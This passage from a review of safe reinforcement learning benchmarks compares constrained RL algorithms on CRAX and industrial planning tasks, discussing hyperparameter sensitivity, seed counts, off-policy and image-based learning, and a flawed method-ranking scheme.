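Plain PPO met the limit in three of the 24 cases. It beat every other method in two of them, and no safety method could have shown much of an advantage there.

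Comparing the Goal results with PPO's also shows an oddity. At the hardest level, Sauté and PPO had almost the same cost (191.0 and 192.7), so they probably behaved alike, yet Sauté's reward was 52.7 and PPO's was 25.7. Another oddity is that the rewards of P3O and FOCOPS nearly doubled from the first level to the second, although the second has more dangerous hazards.

The simplest explanation is that the harder levels used a doubled reward scale for these three methods. Tomilin and colleagues don't discuss it. Halving the scores wouldn't change the winners but would greatly reduce the lead of P3O and FOCOPS over PPO-Lagrangian.

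### Settings can matter more than the method

CRAX took its PPO settings from a library whose defaults suit unconstrained walking robots. One of these settings is the clipping range $\epsilon$. Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on three tasks at the easiest level, with 300 million steps and three seeds. The table shows the reward before and after the change. FOCOPS has only one score per task because it doesn't use clipping.

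| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33.9 → 37.2 | 34.0 → 37.3 | 34.3 → 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Push | 25.3 → 81.2 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 50.3 |
| Reach | 38.0 → 108.7 | 48.8 → 94.6 | 28.9 → 116.4 | 112.9 |

On Push, the rewards of all three PPO-based methods went from well below FOCOPS's to well above it. Their costs stayed close to the limit, at 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian, 25.1 for PID-Lagrangian and 25.9 for P3O. Tuning FOCOPS's own KL coefficient raised its reward to 71.2 in a longer run, still below theirs. FOCOPS therefore probably beat them on this task in the main comparison because their clipping range was poorly chosen.

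This weakens the argument for a shared base, because giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair if those settings suit one method better than another. It also shows again that the parent's score is an unreliable upper bound. Plain PPO, with a clipping range of 0.3 and no cost constraint, earned 64.5 on Push, less than PPO-Lagrangian earned within the cost limit after the change.

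The settings that control the constraint mattered less. Changing them altered the reward by a factor of about 2.5 at most for every method except Sauté. Costs varied even less, and on Goal and Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS ended within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. CRAX's safety results for these methods are therefore more reliable than its reward results.

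Sauté is the exception because the discount on its budget determines whether it meets the limit. CRAX used 0.99, at which a cost incurred at step 300 counts for 5% of its size. Most of the tasks last 1,000 steps or more, so the agent could ignore most of its later costs. Consistent with this, Sauté met the limit comfortably on the easiest level of Reach, where episodes last 200 steps, but had a cost of 94 on Goal. With a discount of 0.999, its cost on Goal fell to 0.2 and its reward to −0.6, so a better discount would have to lie between the two.

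Gronauer had reached a similar conclusion about tuning four years earlier. No single configuration kept the cost within the limit on all tasks, and every algorithm was sensitive to its settings. Gronauer recommends comparing algorithms over a grid of settings, because testing only one can be misleading. Running a grid takes a lot of compute, which may be why many papers still rely on defaults.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

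Two runs of the same algorithm can give very different results with different random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds and calculated how uncertain the average would have been with fewer. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side. This fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, then only slowly after that.

A narrow interval from a few seeds can also be due to chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

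Their results on Reach also differed widely between two experiments. P3O earned 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten seeds, but 31.4 in a tuning experiment with three seeds and the same listed settings and training length. PPO-Lagrangian earned 100.2 in the main comparison and 56.8 in the tuning experiment.

The improvement from a smaller clipping range also comes from three seeds, but it is more credible than that might suggest, because the reward on Push more than doubled for three different methods. An intermediate range of 0.2 gave intermediate rewards for all three.

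Many well-known comparisons used too few seeds to rank methods with similar results. The 2019 Safety Gym study, for example, used three. Five seems a reasonable minimum, but even with ten seeds, the intervals on CRAX's hardest tasks were about 30% of the mean, so a 10% lead there is no evidence that one method is better.

### SAC-Lagrangian and learning from images

SAC-Lagrangian is the usual baseline for methods that reuse stored data. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with PPO-Lagrangian on four tasks at the easiest level, again with 500 million steps. SAC-Lagrangian met the cost limit on all four tasks, but neither method was better overall. SAC-Lagrangian earned 4,988 on the low-ceiling task, compared with 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian did better on Goal and on the Ant speed-limit task, where SAC-Lagrangian's costs of only 5.4 and 0.4 showed that it was too cautious.

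Off-policy training ran at about a third of the speed of on-policy training. On Reach, plain SAC processed 206,000 steps per second and plain PPO processed 621,000, so a full run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 minutes with PPO.

This comparison is a poor test of SAC's main advantage, its need for less data, because 500 million steps give both methods plenty. The buffer also held only the latest million steps, 0.2% of the total, so SAC-Lagrangian learned from fairly recent behaviour. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time, SAC's slower computation would hardly matter.

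Results were much worse when agents had to learn from 64-by-64-pixel camera images instead of exact measurements. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful, not even plain PPO. The difficulty on those tasks is learning to see and move, which a better constraint method would not fix.

On the three Point-robot tasks, agents learned from images, but every method got less reward with a camera on the robot than with exact measurements, and the least with an outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the limit. These results matter because a real robot rarely knows the exact distance to every hazard.

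### A test outside robotics

Most of the evidence for these baselines comes from simulated robots, but Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight OmniSafe algorithms on industrial planning problems, including managing inventory, blending chemicals and scheduling maintenance. The agent receives a cost when it breaks rules such as storage limits or the minimum time a generator must stay on.

Most of these problems are deterministic, so an optimization solver can calculate the best possible reward with every constraint satisfied. Robot benchmarks like Safety Gym don't have this reference point. In one problem, the agent decides which of five generators to run each hour and tries to keep operating expenses low. TRPO-Lagrangian's plan was about 11% more expensive than the solver's and FOCOPS's was about 12% more expensive, and both stayed within the cost limit of 25. These results are fairly good for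 general learning methods, but a company that has the solver would have no reason to use either one.

TRPO-Lagrangian was the strongest algorithm overall. It met the cost limit in five of the eight main test cases, more than any other method. In seven of the eight, no other method had both a higher reward and a lower cost. SAC-Lagrangian met the limit in only two cases, and its PID version in one. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that stored data from older policies made the two SAC methods' cost estimates unreliable. CRAX's small buffer of recent data may have avoided this problem, but the tasks and implementations also differed.

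Their way of choosing the "best-performing" method rewards unsafe policies. They score each method by a weighted difference between normalised reward and normalised cost, try all weightings from pure safety to pure reward, and choose the method that scores highest over the widest range. In the deterministic maintenance problem, this selects SAC-Lagrangian and its PID version, whose cost was 11,461, over 450 times the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian was the only method within the limit, with a cost of 19.9.

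No algorithm met the limit on the chemical blending problem or the two factory scheduling problems. On the scheduling problems, the lowest cost was 71. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these failures to the structure of the problems. A slightly larger batch can make a piece of equipment unavailable or leave too little material for a later step, so a small change in the policy can suddenly make a feasible plan infeasible. PPO, TRPO and SAC all improve a policy through small steps along a gradient, which contains little information about such jumps.
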